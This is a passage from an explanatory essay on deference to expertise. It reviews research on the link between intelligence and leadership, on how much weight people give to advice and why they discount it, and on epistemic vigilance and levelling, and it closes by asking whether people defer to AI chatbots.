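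Experts can overestimate the reach of their own ability too. Linus Pauling, who had won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace, published a book in 1970 recommending large daily doses of vitamin C against the common cold. Many people took his advice. Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker (2013) pooled the trials and found that regular vitamin C didn't make colds less common in the general population, though it shortened them slightly. Pauling knew far more about the chemistry of vitamins than his readers did, so their interest wasn't unreasonable. But his prizes weren't evidence that vitamin C prevents colds, which had to be tested in clinical trials.

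In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that people who pass judgement outside their field often lack both its evidence and the skill to assess that evidence, so they should usually be less confident. The problem is hard for them to notice because they need some knowledge of the new field to see what they are missing. Ballantyne accepts that many questions belong to several fields at once, so an expert can't always avoid trespassing by keeping quiet.

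Relying on experts outside their field does less harm when the specialists in that field aren't much good either. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts over about two decades and found that they did hardly any better in their own specialities than outside them. Someone who wanted to know whether a government would fall therefore lost little by asking an expert on a different country. Choosing the best-known expert didn't help, because the experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues.

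## Whether measured intelligence earns status and leadership

People who ask a surgeon about pensions may be assuming that she is intelligent in general. If people respect and follow others for being intelligent, those who do well on intelligence tests should have more status and be more likely to lead. Both are true, but their advantage is much smaller than people's stated opinions suggest.

### What people say they value

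In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) asked 2,751 people in 14 countries what raises or lowers a person's standing. The full questionnaire listed 240 traits, actions and events, many of which American students had suggested. Participants rated each item's effect on a person's "status and reputation" among their peers, from −4 to +4.

| Trait or event | Average rating |
|---|---|
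| Being a trusted group member | 3.05 |
| Being intelligent | 2.96 |
| Getting accepted at a prestigious university | 2.95 |
| Having a wide range of knowledge | 2.80 |
| Having a job that pays well | 2.64 |
| Being kind | 2.59 |
| Being stupid | −2.71 |
| Being known as a thief | −3.30 |

Only being a trusted member of the group scored higher than being intelligent. The participants were mostly young, with an average age of about 23, which may be why a place at a prestigious university scored higher than a well-paid job. The researchers collected the answers more than a decade before publishing them.

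Participants were presumably imagining someone whose intelligence was known to their peers, so their answers show the value of a reputation for intelligence. They also rated each item separately, so they didn't have to choose between a clever colleague and a kind one.

Other people's intelligence isn't always welcome. Participants thought that having a spouse more intelligent than oneself raised a woman's status but lowered a man's.

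Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, used the same ratings to study why some traits bring status. They asked 515 Americans how far each of the 240 items showed that a person was able to benefit others, willing to benefit them, able to harm them or willing to harm them. They checked which of these four judgements predicted the status ratings from the 14 countries.

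Ability and willingness to help others both predicted higher status, even after adjusting for the other three judgements. The ability to harm others added a little to men's status and had no clear effect on women's. Willingness to harm had no clear effect on the status of either. If intelligence works like the other traits on the list, people should gain less status from it when they keep their good ideas to themselves.

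This seems to conflict with the moon-landing experiment, in which students whom the others feared had more influence over the group. Durkee and colleagues suspect that temporary groups of strangers don't work like established ones. The two studies also measured different things, and people can give way to a bully without thinking that bullying has improved his reputation.

### What people expect of a leader

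People also expect leaders to be intelligent. In *A Test of Leadership Categorization Theory* (1984), Robert Lord, Roseanne Foti and Christy De Vader argued that we have a mental picture of a typical leader, called a prototype, and accept people as leaders when they resemble it. Of the 59 characteristics they studied, intelligence was the most typical of leaders.

People outside the United States share this expectation. Deanne Den Hartog and colleagues (1999) analysed a survey in which middle managers from 62 cultures rated whether various attributes help or hinder someone in being an outstanding leader. "Intelligent" was among the few attributes that managers almost everywhere rated as a help, along with "honest", "decisive" and "dependable".

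An expectation like this can work in two ways. A group might choose its most intelligent member as leader, or it might assume that its leader is intelligent, however that person came to lead.

### What test scores obtain

Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004) pooled 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership*. Some studies looked at who emerged as the leader of a group, and others at how effective existing leaders were. After correcting for measurement error, Judge and his colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership.

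Correcting for range restriction as well raised the correlation to 0.27. Range restriction is a problem in studies of managers because few people with very low scores become managers. A study that compares managers only with one another will therefore underestimate how much intelligence matters in the whole population.

An earlier meta-analysis by Lord, De Vader and Alliger (1986) put the correlation at 0.50, but it covered far fewer studies and was about whom people perceived as leaders. If intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.50 means that the more intelligent of two people is also the more successful leader 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.27 the figure is 59%, and with 0.21 it is 57%.

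Judge and his colleagues also found that leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed than to their scores on written tests. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) cites a correlation of just 0.17 from the same meta-analysis between tested intelligence and outcomes such as how effective people thought a leader was. With that correlation, the more intelligent of two leaders would be rated higher about 55% of the time.

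A leader's intelligence mattered more when the leader was under little stress and when the leader gave the group clear directions. Both findings make sense if intelligence helps by improving the leader's decisions. Stress makes it harder to think, and a group can't benefit from a leader's decisions if it isn't told what to do.

People place intelligence near the top of a list of 240 things that bring status, but test scores only weakly predict who will lead, partly because colleagues often misjudge how intelligent someone is. Suppose, hypothetically, that test scores correlate at 0.3 with how clever people seem, and that seeming clever correlates at 0.6 with leadership. If test scores affected leadership in no other way, they would correlate with it at 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The correlation could therefore be as low as the one in the meta-analysis even if people cared a great deal about intelligence.

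### Do leaders look clever because they lead?

Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, tested the idea that intelligent people become leaders because others see them as intellectually competent. They studied 347 business students at an American university who took part in an assessment centre, where organisations or teachers watch people do a series of exercises. The results fitted this idea, and the researchers concluded that perceived competence "might be an important mechanism" by which people come to lead small groups.

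Another explanation could also fit. A student might take charge because he is outgoing, and the others might then decide that he must be clever. Perceived intelligence and leadership would still go together, but the leadership would have come first.

Ronald Humphrey's *How Work Roles Influence Perception* (1985) showed that people's roles can affect how intelligent others think they are. Humphrey set up a mock office with managers and clerks. For two hours the managers did the skilled work and gave instructions, while the clerks did repetitive jobs. Everyone then rated one another. Both groups rated the managers as more intelligent than the clerks, although they had all seen Humphrey assign the roles at random.

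Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) had found something similar with a quiz. They randomly picked one student in each pair to write difficult questions on any subject they knew about, and the other student answered them. The students who answered then rated the questioners' general knowledge at 67 out of 100 and their own at 41. They hadn't allowed for the questioners being able to avoid subjects they knew nothing about.

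Managers have much the same advantage. They choose what a meeting will discuss, often know things that their staff don't, and can speak at length without being interrupted. So part of the strong relationship between seeming intelligent and leading probably exists because leading makes people seem more intelligent. A halo effect can also inflate the relationship when the same people rate both intelligence and leadership.

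Test scores don't have this problem, since putting someone in charge of an office is unlikely to make them much better at logic puzzles. The correlations of about 0.2 are therefore better evidence that intelligence helps people become leaders or lead well. They still don't show that anyone deferred to intelligence. People who do well on tests tend to stay in education longer, and an employer may promote them for their degrees. Their staff would then follow them because of their position.

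### Four models of influence

A correlation also measures only a linear trend, in which each extra point of intelligence helps as much as the last. But a group might prefer a leader who is cleverer than most of its members, though not so clever that they can't understand her. The correlation would then average the benefit of extra intelligence at the lower end of the scale with the penalty at the top.

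*Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's collection of summaries of his own papers, describes four models of this idea that he published in 1985. They all start from a bell curve with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16 points. For someone who is z standard deviations above the average, Φ(z) is the share of people who score lower. At an IQ of 116, z is 1 and Φ(z) is 84%.

In Model 1, people's influence depends only on the share of the population they outscore, so it equals Φ(z). Someone who goes from an IQ of 100 to 116 overtakes another 34%. Going from 116 to 132 adds only 14%, and going from 132 to 148 adds 2%. Extra intelligence never reduces influence, but above an IQ of about 120 it makes little difference.

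Model 2 adds the need to be understood. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone who is up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are. Beyond that, they find the speaker's language and solutions too complicated. The potential followers are then the people who score below the leader by no more than one standard deviation, and their share of the population is

Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)

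The pool of potential followers is largest when its IQ range is centred on the average, where people are most concentrated. The leader then has an IQ of 108, half a standard deviation above average, and 38% of people are potential followers.

Model 3 adds critics. People who are more intelligent than the leader can spot her mistakes and offer better ideas, so Simonton subtracted their share of the population, which is 1 − Φ(z). Influence is now

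Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − [1 − Φ(z)] = 2Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1) − 1

To find the peak, we need the point at which a little more intelligence neither adds to influence nor takes away from it. If φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, that point is where

2φ(z) = φ(z − 1)

The height of the curve is proportional to e raised to the power −z²/2. Dividing φ(z − 1) by φ(z) therefore gives e raised to the power z − ½, and this has to equal 2. Taking logarithms,

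z = ½ + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

This corresponds to an IQ of about 119. Below it, influence rises with intelligence, and above it, influence falls.

| z | IQ | Can follow the leader | More intelligent than the leader | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 34% | 50% | −0.16 |
| 1 | 116 | 34% | 16% | 0.18 |
| 1.19 | 119 | 31% | 12% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 132 | 14% | 2% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 148 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.02 |

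The top of the curve is nearly flat, so it hardly matters whether a leader has an IQ of 116 or 122. At higher IQs, influence falls severely. Someone with an IQ of 148 has almost no critics but also almost no followers, and has the same influence as someone with an IQ of 106.

Model 4 allows for groups with different averages. A parliament and a street gang are unlikely to have the same average IQ, and the ideal leader of each would have a somewhat higher IQ than its members. Simonton predicted a gap of 8 to 20 points, depending on the version of the model. Antonakis and colleagues explain that the gap should be smaller in groups that mostly want emotional support and larger in those that mostly want to get a task done.

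### Does a leader have to be understood?

The curve falls only because of the assumption about being understood. Without it, everyone less intelligent than a leader would follow her, and her influence would keep growing with her intelligence.

Simonton's assumption has some support. The worst students in the Cornell grammar experiment were also the worst at recognising good answers, as one would expect if people struggle to appreciate ability far above their own. But there's nothing special about one standard deviation. If people can follow someone up to c standard deviations above them, the same derivation puts the peak at

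z = c/2 + (ln 2)/c

The best IQ for a leader is 119 when c is 1 and 122 when c is 2, so we would learn little about how large a gap people can cope with from finding a peak near 120. The fall beyond the peak would be more informative, because a leader with an IQ of 148 has about a tenth of the ideal leader's influence when c is 1 but more than a quarter when c is 2.

The models also assume that very intelligent people don't simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues defend this by arguing that simple language might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. That may be true of some leaders, but good teachers often explain difficult things simply without losing respect. The assumption would need testing before anyone applied these models to a particular manager, let alone an AI system.

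More fundamentally, followers who must understand a leader's reasoning before accepting her conclusion are hardly deferring to her. Deference is most useful when the reasoning is too hard to follow, as it is for the surgeon's friend. Simonton's models should therefore work best for a committee that debates each proposal, and worst when people can check an adviser's record instead.

### The test on managers

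Antonakis and colleagues were the first to test these predictions directly. They studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, over six years. To stop managers from choosing friendly raters, the researchers asked the companies' personnel departments for the names of subordinates, colleagues and bosses. A total of 2,905 people rated the managers anonymously, an average of between seven and eight per manager.

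The researchers had intelligence scores for only 171 of the 379 managers, because there often wasn't time for the test, the 12-minute Wonderlic, at the start of the leadership workshop. They found no sign that the managers without scores differed from the others in personality, age or sex, and a second analysis that included all 379 gave similar results.

The researchers estimated that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, based on the test publisher's figures for office workers. Under Model 4, the ideal leader's IQ is about 18 points above that average, so they predicted that ratings would peak at an IQ of 124.

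Their statistical model allowed ratings to rise and then fall as intelligence increased. It controlled for each manager's age, sex and scores on five personality traits, and for company, country and year. The controls for company and country matter because some workplaces might both hire cleverer managers and give more generous ratings.

The raters described how often a manager did various things, and the researchers grouped these into 13 leadership styles. Ten of them are styles people associate with good leaders, such as inspiring staff, setting a strategy and helping people past obstacles. For eight of the ten, ratings rose with intelligence to a peak between 117 and 122, then fell. The peaks averaged 120.

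Intelligence seemed to matter a good deal for managers with below-average scores. But its simple correlations with the ten good styles were only 0.04 to 0.18, in line with the meta-analysis, so a researcher who looked only at those would have concluded that it barely mattered.

The researchers had also predicted the reverse pattern for three poor leadership styles, such as avoiding decisions or stepping in only after things have gone wrong. If staff had found very intelligent managers ineffective, they should have rated them higher on these styles, but intelligence had no clear effect on any of the three.

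### How sure is the fall above 120?

The next table shows how steeply the average rating for the eight styles changed at different levels of intelligence. A slope of 0.5 means that ratings were rising by half a standard deviation per standard deviation of intelligence (about 12 IQ points among these managers). The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the published test statistics.

| Manager's IQ | Slope | Plausible range |
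|---|---|---|
| 106 | 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.94 |
| 111 (the average) | 0.33 | 0.06 to 0.60 |
| 120 | 0 | |
| 124 | −0.37 | −0.74 to 0.00 |
| 128 | −0.61 | −1.11 to −0.11 |

The rise at the lower end is fairly clear, but the fall is less certain. The estimated slope is negative at 124, the predicted peak, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the eight slopes from zero when they tested them together. At 128, the average slope is probably negative, though it could be shallow or very steep.

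Few managers scored that high. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 40 of the 171 managers would have had an IQ above 120, and only about ten above 128. The researchers found one possible outlier, and leaving it out made the result slightly stronger. They also found that including intelligence improved predictions of managers' ratings, even for managers whose data they had left out when fitting the model.

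But the shape of the curve is partly an assumption. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve, which has to bend at the same rate everywhere. If ratings rose steeply and then levelled off, as in Model 1, the best-fitting quadratic could still turn downwards at the top, where there were few managers to constrain the fit. Uri Simonsohn showed in *Two Lines* (2018) that this method often finds a rise and fall where there isn't one. He recommends fitting one straight line to the low scores and another to the high scores, then checking that they slope in opposite directions. The slopes in the table can't provide this check because they all come from the same quadratic.

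The managers took the test in English, which was probably a second language for most of them, since the largest group worked in Switzerland and many others in the Netherlands, France and Germany. Some of the differences in their scores may reflect how fast they could read English.

The peak was four points lower than the researchers had predicted, which could easily be chance. They suggest they may have overestimated the subordinates' average IQ, or that the managers' jobs involved more emotional support than they had assumed. Agreeable managers got notably better ratings, which fits the second explanation. The subordinates' IQs may also have varied less than the general population's. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 15, and people could still follow someone 15 points above them, the formula for the peak would put the ideal manager about 12 points above the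 group's average, at 118. Nobody tested the subordinates, so the study can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show whether anyone had trouble understanding the cleverest managers.

### Ratings and results

Ratings are a reasonable measure of whether people approve of a manager, but staff have to follow a manager's instructions whether they approve or not, so the study doesn't show whose judgement they trusted. The raters also often disagreed. Only about 16% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between managers, so the researchers averaged several ratings for each manager.

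Ratings also do not measure how well a manager's decisions turned out. Antonakis and colleagues stress this because a very intelligent manager might make excellent decisions and still seem remote. They reject Malcolm Gladwell's claim in *Outliers* (2008) that an IQ above about 120 brings no measurable real-world advantage.

Estimates of American presidents' intelligence correlate at 0.55 with historians' ratings of how well they governed, but the brightest presidents tended to win election by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand".

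The evidence on presidents is weaker than it looks. The data covered only 41 of them, and most never took an intelligence test, so researchers had to estimate their IQs from what biographers wrote. A biographer who knows that a president succeeded may describe him as more brilliant for that reason, just as Humphrey's clerks did with their managers. Historians are also better educated than most voters, so they may find a sophisticated president easier to appreciate.

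High intelligence doesn't seem to be a handicap at the top of large companies. Antonakis and colleagues cite Jonathan Wai and Heiner Rindermann (2015), who found that people in the top 1% of intelligence were heavily overrepresented among the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies. But Wai and Rindermann inferred intelligence from the universities the executives had attended, so the boards that appointed them may have been impressed either by how they thought or by the name of the university.

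## How much weight people give to better-informed advice, and why they hold back

A board can appoint a chief executive for her intelligence, and her staff can rate her highly, without any of them changing an opinion because she disagrees with it. To see how far people defer to someone's judgement, psychologists usually ask them to estimate something, show them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight of advice is how much of the gap they close:

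weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the surgeon's friend guesses that he will need 30 days off work after his operation. She tells him 80, and he plans for 50. The gap between their estimates was 50 days and he moved 20 days towards hers, so the weight of her advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored her and 1 if he had taken her figure.

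### The best weight

How far he should move depends on how wrong each of them tends to be. Suppose his guesses have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 days and hers of 10, that neither of them regularly guesses too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If he gives her estimate a weight of w, the variance of his final error is

V = (1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

V is smallest where a tiny change in w makes no difference to it, so we set the derivative to zero:

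−2(1 − w) × 20² + 2w × 10² = 0

w = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 400 / 500 = 0.8

The best weight to give advice is generally one's own error variance divided by the sum of one's own and the adviser's error variances. Two equally accurate people should therefore average their estimates.

| Weight he gives the surgeon | Typical error of his final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 days |
| 0.3 | 14.3 days |
| 0.5 | 11.2 days |
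| 0.8 | 8.9 days |
| 1 | 10.0 days |

Giving his own guess a little weight produces a better estimate than using the surgeon's alone. That favours Lange's "total evidence" view over Zagzebski's preemption, but only while their errors are independent. If the same article had misled them both, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on her estimate would be exactly 1 and his guess would add nothing. If their errors were independent but her typical error were only 2 days, the best weight on her estimate would be 0.99, just a hundredth less than preemption would give it.

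The surgeon's friend can't know these figures. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same rule and then calculate what happens when people misjudge who is better. The surgeon's error variance is a quarter of her friend's. If he thinks it is three quarters, he will give her estimate a weight of 0.57, and his typical error will rise from 8.9 days to 10.3. He can be badly wrong about their relative ability and still get most of the benefit of her advice.

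### What people do with advice

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw another student's estimate, picked at random for each question, and could change their answers. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

The advisers were students like themselves, so the best weight to give their advice was about 0.5. The students gave it an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than 0.5. In Yaniv's sample question, the student guessed that the canal opened in 1905 and the adviser guessed 1830. It opened in 1869. A student who moved by the average amount would have answered 1885, and one who moved halfway would have answered 1867 or 1868.

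People tend to give their own opinion more weight than advice, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. Students who knew more gave less weight to advice, which makes sense. They also gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. It's harder to judge whether that is sensible, because a surprising answer could mean that either person is wrong. But someone who knows little will often find good advice surprising, and may then ignore it when it would help most.

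*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 when the researchers' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice, for example by calling the adviser an expert. Journals may have been more likely to publish studies in which people took more advice, and correcting for this lowers the 0.48 to 0.41. The participants' age, sex and culture made no detectable difference, though very few studies included children or old people.

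Someone who gave the heart surgeon a weight of 0.48 would be treating her as slightly less accurate than himself. The comparison is only approximate, because the experts in these experiments weren't all twice as accurate as the participants. *Context of advice* points out that researchers often can't tell exactly what the best weight would have been.

The average weight people give to advice can also misrepresent what individuals do. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) divide people's responses into ignoring the advice, adopting it and compromising. If six people in ten keep their own answer, two adopt the advice and two move halfway towards it, the average weight is 0.3, although nobody gave the advice that weight. In experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), people chose either their own answer or the adviser's about half the time.

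Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, could calculate the best response on each trial. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an answer from one of seven advisers presented as artificial, gave a final answer, and then learned the correct one. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, who gave their advice an average weight of about 0.36.

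One adviser was right about 20 percentage points more often than the participants. Its advice improved their accuracy by 16 points, but they still ended up 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants both success rates in advance, but participants still finished 4 points below the better adviser. Participants gave more weight to accurate advisers, but not nearly enough. They also gave extra weight to advisers who were generally more confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate.

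Adding advisers doesn't help as much as it should either. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best total weight is 0.67 for two opinions, 0.80 for four and 0.89 for eight.

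These findings don't show whether people are responding to an adviser's ability or rank. Dilek Önkal and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two by giving people forecasts from advisers who differed in track record and professional standing. People gave more weight to advice from those with a good track record. High standing alone did not increase an adviser's influence, but low standing reduced it. When laypeople knew both, they relied mostly on the track record. Professionals used both, which is surprising because they should have been better able to interpret a track record.

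### Equal say for unequal partners

People also adjust too little for differences in ability when they decide together. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) had pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China try to spot a faint target on a screen. Each gave a private answer, and then one decided for both. Partners gave their two opinions nearly equal weight, however much better one of them was at the task. They did so even when the researchers told them about the gap or paid them for joint accuracy.

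The better partner loses by this. If the surgeon and her friend gave each other equal say, their joint estimate would have a typical error of 11.2 days, and she would do better alone. The average of two independent estimates has a variance of

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 4

where σ₁ is the better person's typical error and σ₂ the other's. This is smaller than σ₁² only if σ₂² is less than 3σ₁², so an average beats the better person only when the weaker one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large.

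In an earlier experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues (2010), pairs who talked over their disagreements did better than their better member alone when the two were similarly good at the task, but not when one was much worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* attributes this to a limit on what partners could tell each other. They could say how confident they were but not how reliable their confidence was, so a poor observer who felt certain sounded just like a good one who did. According to *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone when the weaker partner's sensitivity was less than 0.4 times the stronger's.

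In private, people favour their own opinions over advice, while in pairs they give both opinions almost equal weight. When partners differ in ability, the weaker one gives the stronger one's opinion too little weight, and the stronger one gives the weaker one's too much. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that treating opinions equally may avoid conflict or spread the responsibility for a hard decision. Members of small groups also tend to match each other's displays of confidence, which makes differences in ability harder to see.

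### Why people keep to their own answer

According to Yaniv, people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The surgeon's friend remembers that his brother-in-law was back at work a month after an operation. The surgeon tells him only "80 days", without describing the hundreds of patients she remembers.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked people to estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some participants knew which food it was and could form an opinion first, while others saw only the estimates. Those who saw only the estimates gave more accurate answers, because they had no opinion of their own to favour, but they were less confident in those answers.

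But an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier (2018) counts against this explanation. They secretly swapped the labels on some of the answers, so that participants saw their own earlier answer as someone else's and the other person's as theirs. Participants favoured whichever answer they believed was their own. If they had been relying on their original reasons, they should have preferred the answer labelled as advice.

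A simpler account, which *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists among the possible causes of discounting, is that people anchor on the first number they think of and don't adjust far enough. The swap also counts against this account, because the number they had first thought of was now the adviser's.

People may instead be protecting their standing, in other people's eyes or their own. Taking advice means admitting that someone else knows better, and Bailey and colleagues suggest that people may want to stay autonomous and think well of themselves. If autonomy mattered much, we might expect people in individualistic countries to discount advice more, but the meta-analysis found no such difference. The dot experiment also gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because its participants had no human adviser to lose face to. They could still have been protecting their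 opinion of themselves, and the more overconfident participants did discount advice more. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, likewise found that people's confidence in their first answer and their lack of trust in the advice together predicted how much they discounted it.

The wish to share responsibility, by contrast, gives people a reason to take advice they don't think much of. Yaniv cites Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer (1997) for the idea that asking for advice spreads responsibility for the outcome, and another study in which accountants sought advice on complex audits partly so they could justify their decisions. This could help explain why people give even an unpromising adviser a weight of 0.32. If the adviser's typical error is 40 and their own is 20, the best weight is only 0.2. Pride would then lead people to give good advice too little weight, while the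 wish to share responsibility would lead them to give bad advice too much, which would explain why the weights are close together.

### Suspicion as insurance

The formula for the best weight leaves out the possibility that an adviser is lying. In *Epistemic vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people depend so much on what others tell them that they must have mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, to avoid being misled by accident or on purpose. They think the main danger lies in other people's interests and honesty, more than in their competence, because an adviser's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. If the surgeon's clinic earns a large fee for each valve it replaces, her friend has a reason to be careful that has nothing to do with her skill.

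People can take account of both an adviser's ability and interests. Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner (1979) asked people to judge what used cars were worth, based on estimates from advisers who had examined them. The advisers varied in how much they knew about cars, and some were friends of the buyer or the seller. Participants gave more weight to the more knowledgeable advisers, but they also allowed for whose side an adviser was on, and did so more when the adviser was an expert.

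Holding back protects people from someone who only claims to be an expert. Suppose the surgeon's friend has unknowingly asked an impostor whose typical error is 40 days. If he gives the impostor's advice a weight of 0.8, his own typical error rises from 20 days to 32. With a weight of 0.48 it rises to about 22, and with any weight below 0.4 it is no higher than 20. If he thought about 22% of people who call themselves heart surgeons were impostors of this kind, and he couldn't tell which, 0.48 would be the best weight to give each one's advice.

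That proportion is absurd for heart surgeons but perhaps not for people who offer share tips on the internet. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes a similar point about experiments in general: participants would earn more if they took more advice, but in everyday life trusting too easily can do them great harm. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, which is how people would behave if their main worry was being cheated.

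The participants in the dot experiment had no reason to be suspicious, because their advisers were computer programs with nothing to gain and the right answer appeared after every trial. Suspicion can explain why they discounted the advice only if it is a general habit that persists even when there is no risk. Trouche and his colleagues favour this explanation. It's plausible but hard to test, because such a habit would fit almost any result.

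If the idea is right, people should be much easier to persuade when they can check the reasons for themselves. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* describes argument as having evolved to reduce what people lose by ignoring good advice. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle that only 9% of them solved alone. When groups of five or six discussed it, three-quarters of the groups reached the right answer. If the surgeon wants her friend to plan for 80 days, she may be more likely to persuade him by explaining how slowly a breastbone heals than by reminding him how many operations she has done.

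### Able, but on whose side?

People's opinions of scientists clearly show the difference between ability and goodwill. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Participants rated scientists on twelve scales covering competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, according to *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data. One scale ran from "very inexpert" to "very expert", and another from "not concerned about people's well-being" to "very concerned".

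Scientists' average trust score was 3.62 out of 5, and no country had low trust in them. They scored higher on competence, at 4.02. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 56% thought that most of them cared about people's well-being. So about a fifth of the public would accept that scientists are competent without being sure that they work for the public's benefit. The questionnaire didn't work quite the same way in every language, so small differences between countries mean little.

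Surveys in Germany found the same order (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022, *An anchor in troubled times*). In November 2020, 71% of respondents agreed that scientists deserved trust because they were experts, 64% because they worked by rules and standards, and 45% because they did research in the public interest.

These answers don't show that people demand goodwill before they will listen, and people may think it matters less than competence. According to *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust during the coronavirus pandemic, some research has found that trust in scientists is more closely linked to their perceived competence than to their perceived benevolence. How much goodwill matters probably depends on the subject. Hardly anyone needs to know whether an astronomer is kind before believing her about an eclipse, but when a scientist advises a government to close schools, people may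 reasonably want to know whether she has considered what they would have to give up.

### Cutting people down to size

An able and well-meaning person may still expect more influence than others want to give. In a text reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm credits Richard Lee with noticing how strongly the !Kung of the Kalahari restrict the rise of any one man, including their leaders. Anthropologists call this levelling. Boehm (1993) surveyed 48 small societies and found that followers commonly controlled their leaders through criticism, ridicule and disobedience, and in extreme cases by deserting or killing them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the followers together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

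The insults that Kalahari hunters hear about their meat are a mild example. Lee (1969) learned about them when he bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast and everyone told him it was a bag of bones, though they ate it with great enjoyment. One of the men later explained the insults by saying that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his inferiors.

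Cheng, in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (2020), argues that hierarchies based on dominance are less stable than those based on prestige, because intimidation can make people comply but gives them a reason to resist. Daniel Redhead and colleagues (2019) found some support for this in student project groups followed for 16 weeks. Both dominant and prestigious students had high rank at first, but dominance mattered less over time.

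Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2006) found that groups were also less accepting of people who merely thought they had more status than the others gave them. By contrast, the business students who claimed to recognise "Queen Shaddock" ended the term with high status. Overrating one's knowledge seems to be safer than overrating one's position, perhaps because others hope to use that knowledge, whereas one member's rise in position lowers somebody else's.

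### Are people credulous towards experts?

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think, and that they more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Experiments on advice mostly support this view. On average, people move less than halfway towards the advice they are given, even when the adviser is described as an expert. They are also reluctant to follow an adviser whose better record they have seen.

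These experiments begin by asking people for their own estimate, because the weight they give to advice can't be calculated without one. But in real life, people often consult an expert because they have no idea what the answer is. The calorie experiment suggests that people without an opinion to defend make much better use of what others tell them, but they are presumably also easier to mislead. The psychiatrists who listened to Dr Fox, for example, had no views of their own on mathematical game theory to weigh against his.

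Being slow to trust doesn't make people good at choosing whom to trust. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled the research on detecting lies and found that people could tell lies from truth only 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people gave more weight to an adviser whom the researchers had merely described as an expert, a description that could also have helped an impostor.

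Most experiments also use low-stakes questions and anonymous advisers. In 111 of the meta-analysis's 129 datasets, participants dealt with their adviser through a computer, and in only two did they meet face to face. A patient face to face with a heart surgeon may find it harder to disagree with her, and he may also have more reason to agree. He already had a rough idea of how long he would be off work, so he might still take a few weeks off her estimate, but he has no opinion about which kind of valve she should put in.

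## Whether people defer to AI systems because they seem intelligent

Before deciding on his operation, the surgeon's friend might ask a chatbot which kind of valve he should have. It would answer within seconds in fluent, confident prose, and he would be no better able to check its answer than the surgeon's. A chatbot has no age, clothes or waiting list, so he would lack most of the cues he used to judge the surgeon, but he would still get an impression of how clever it was.

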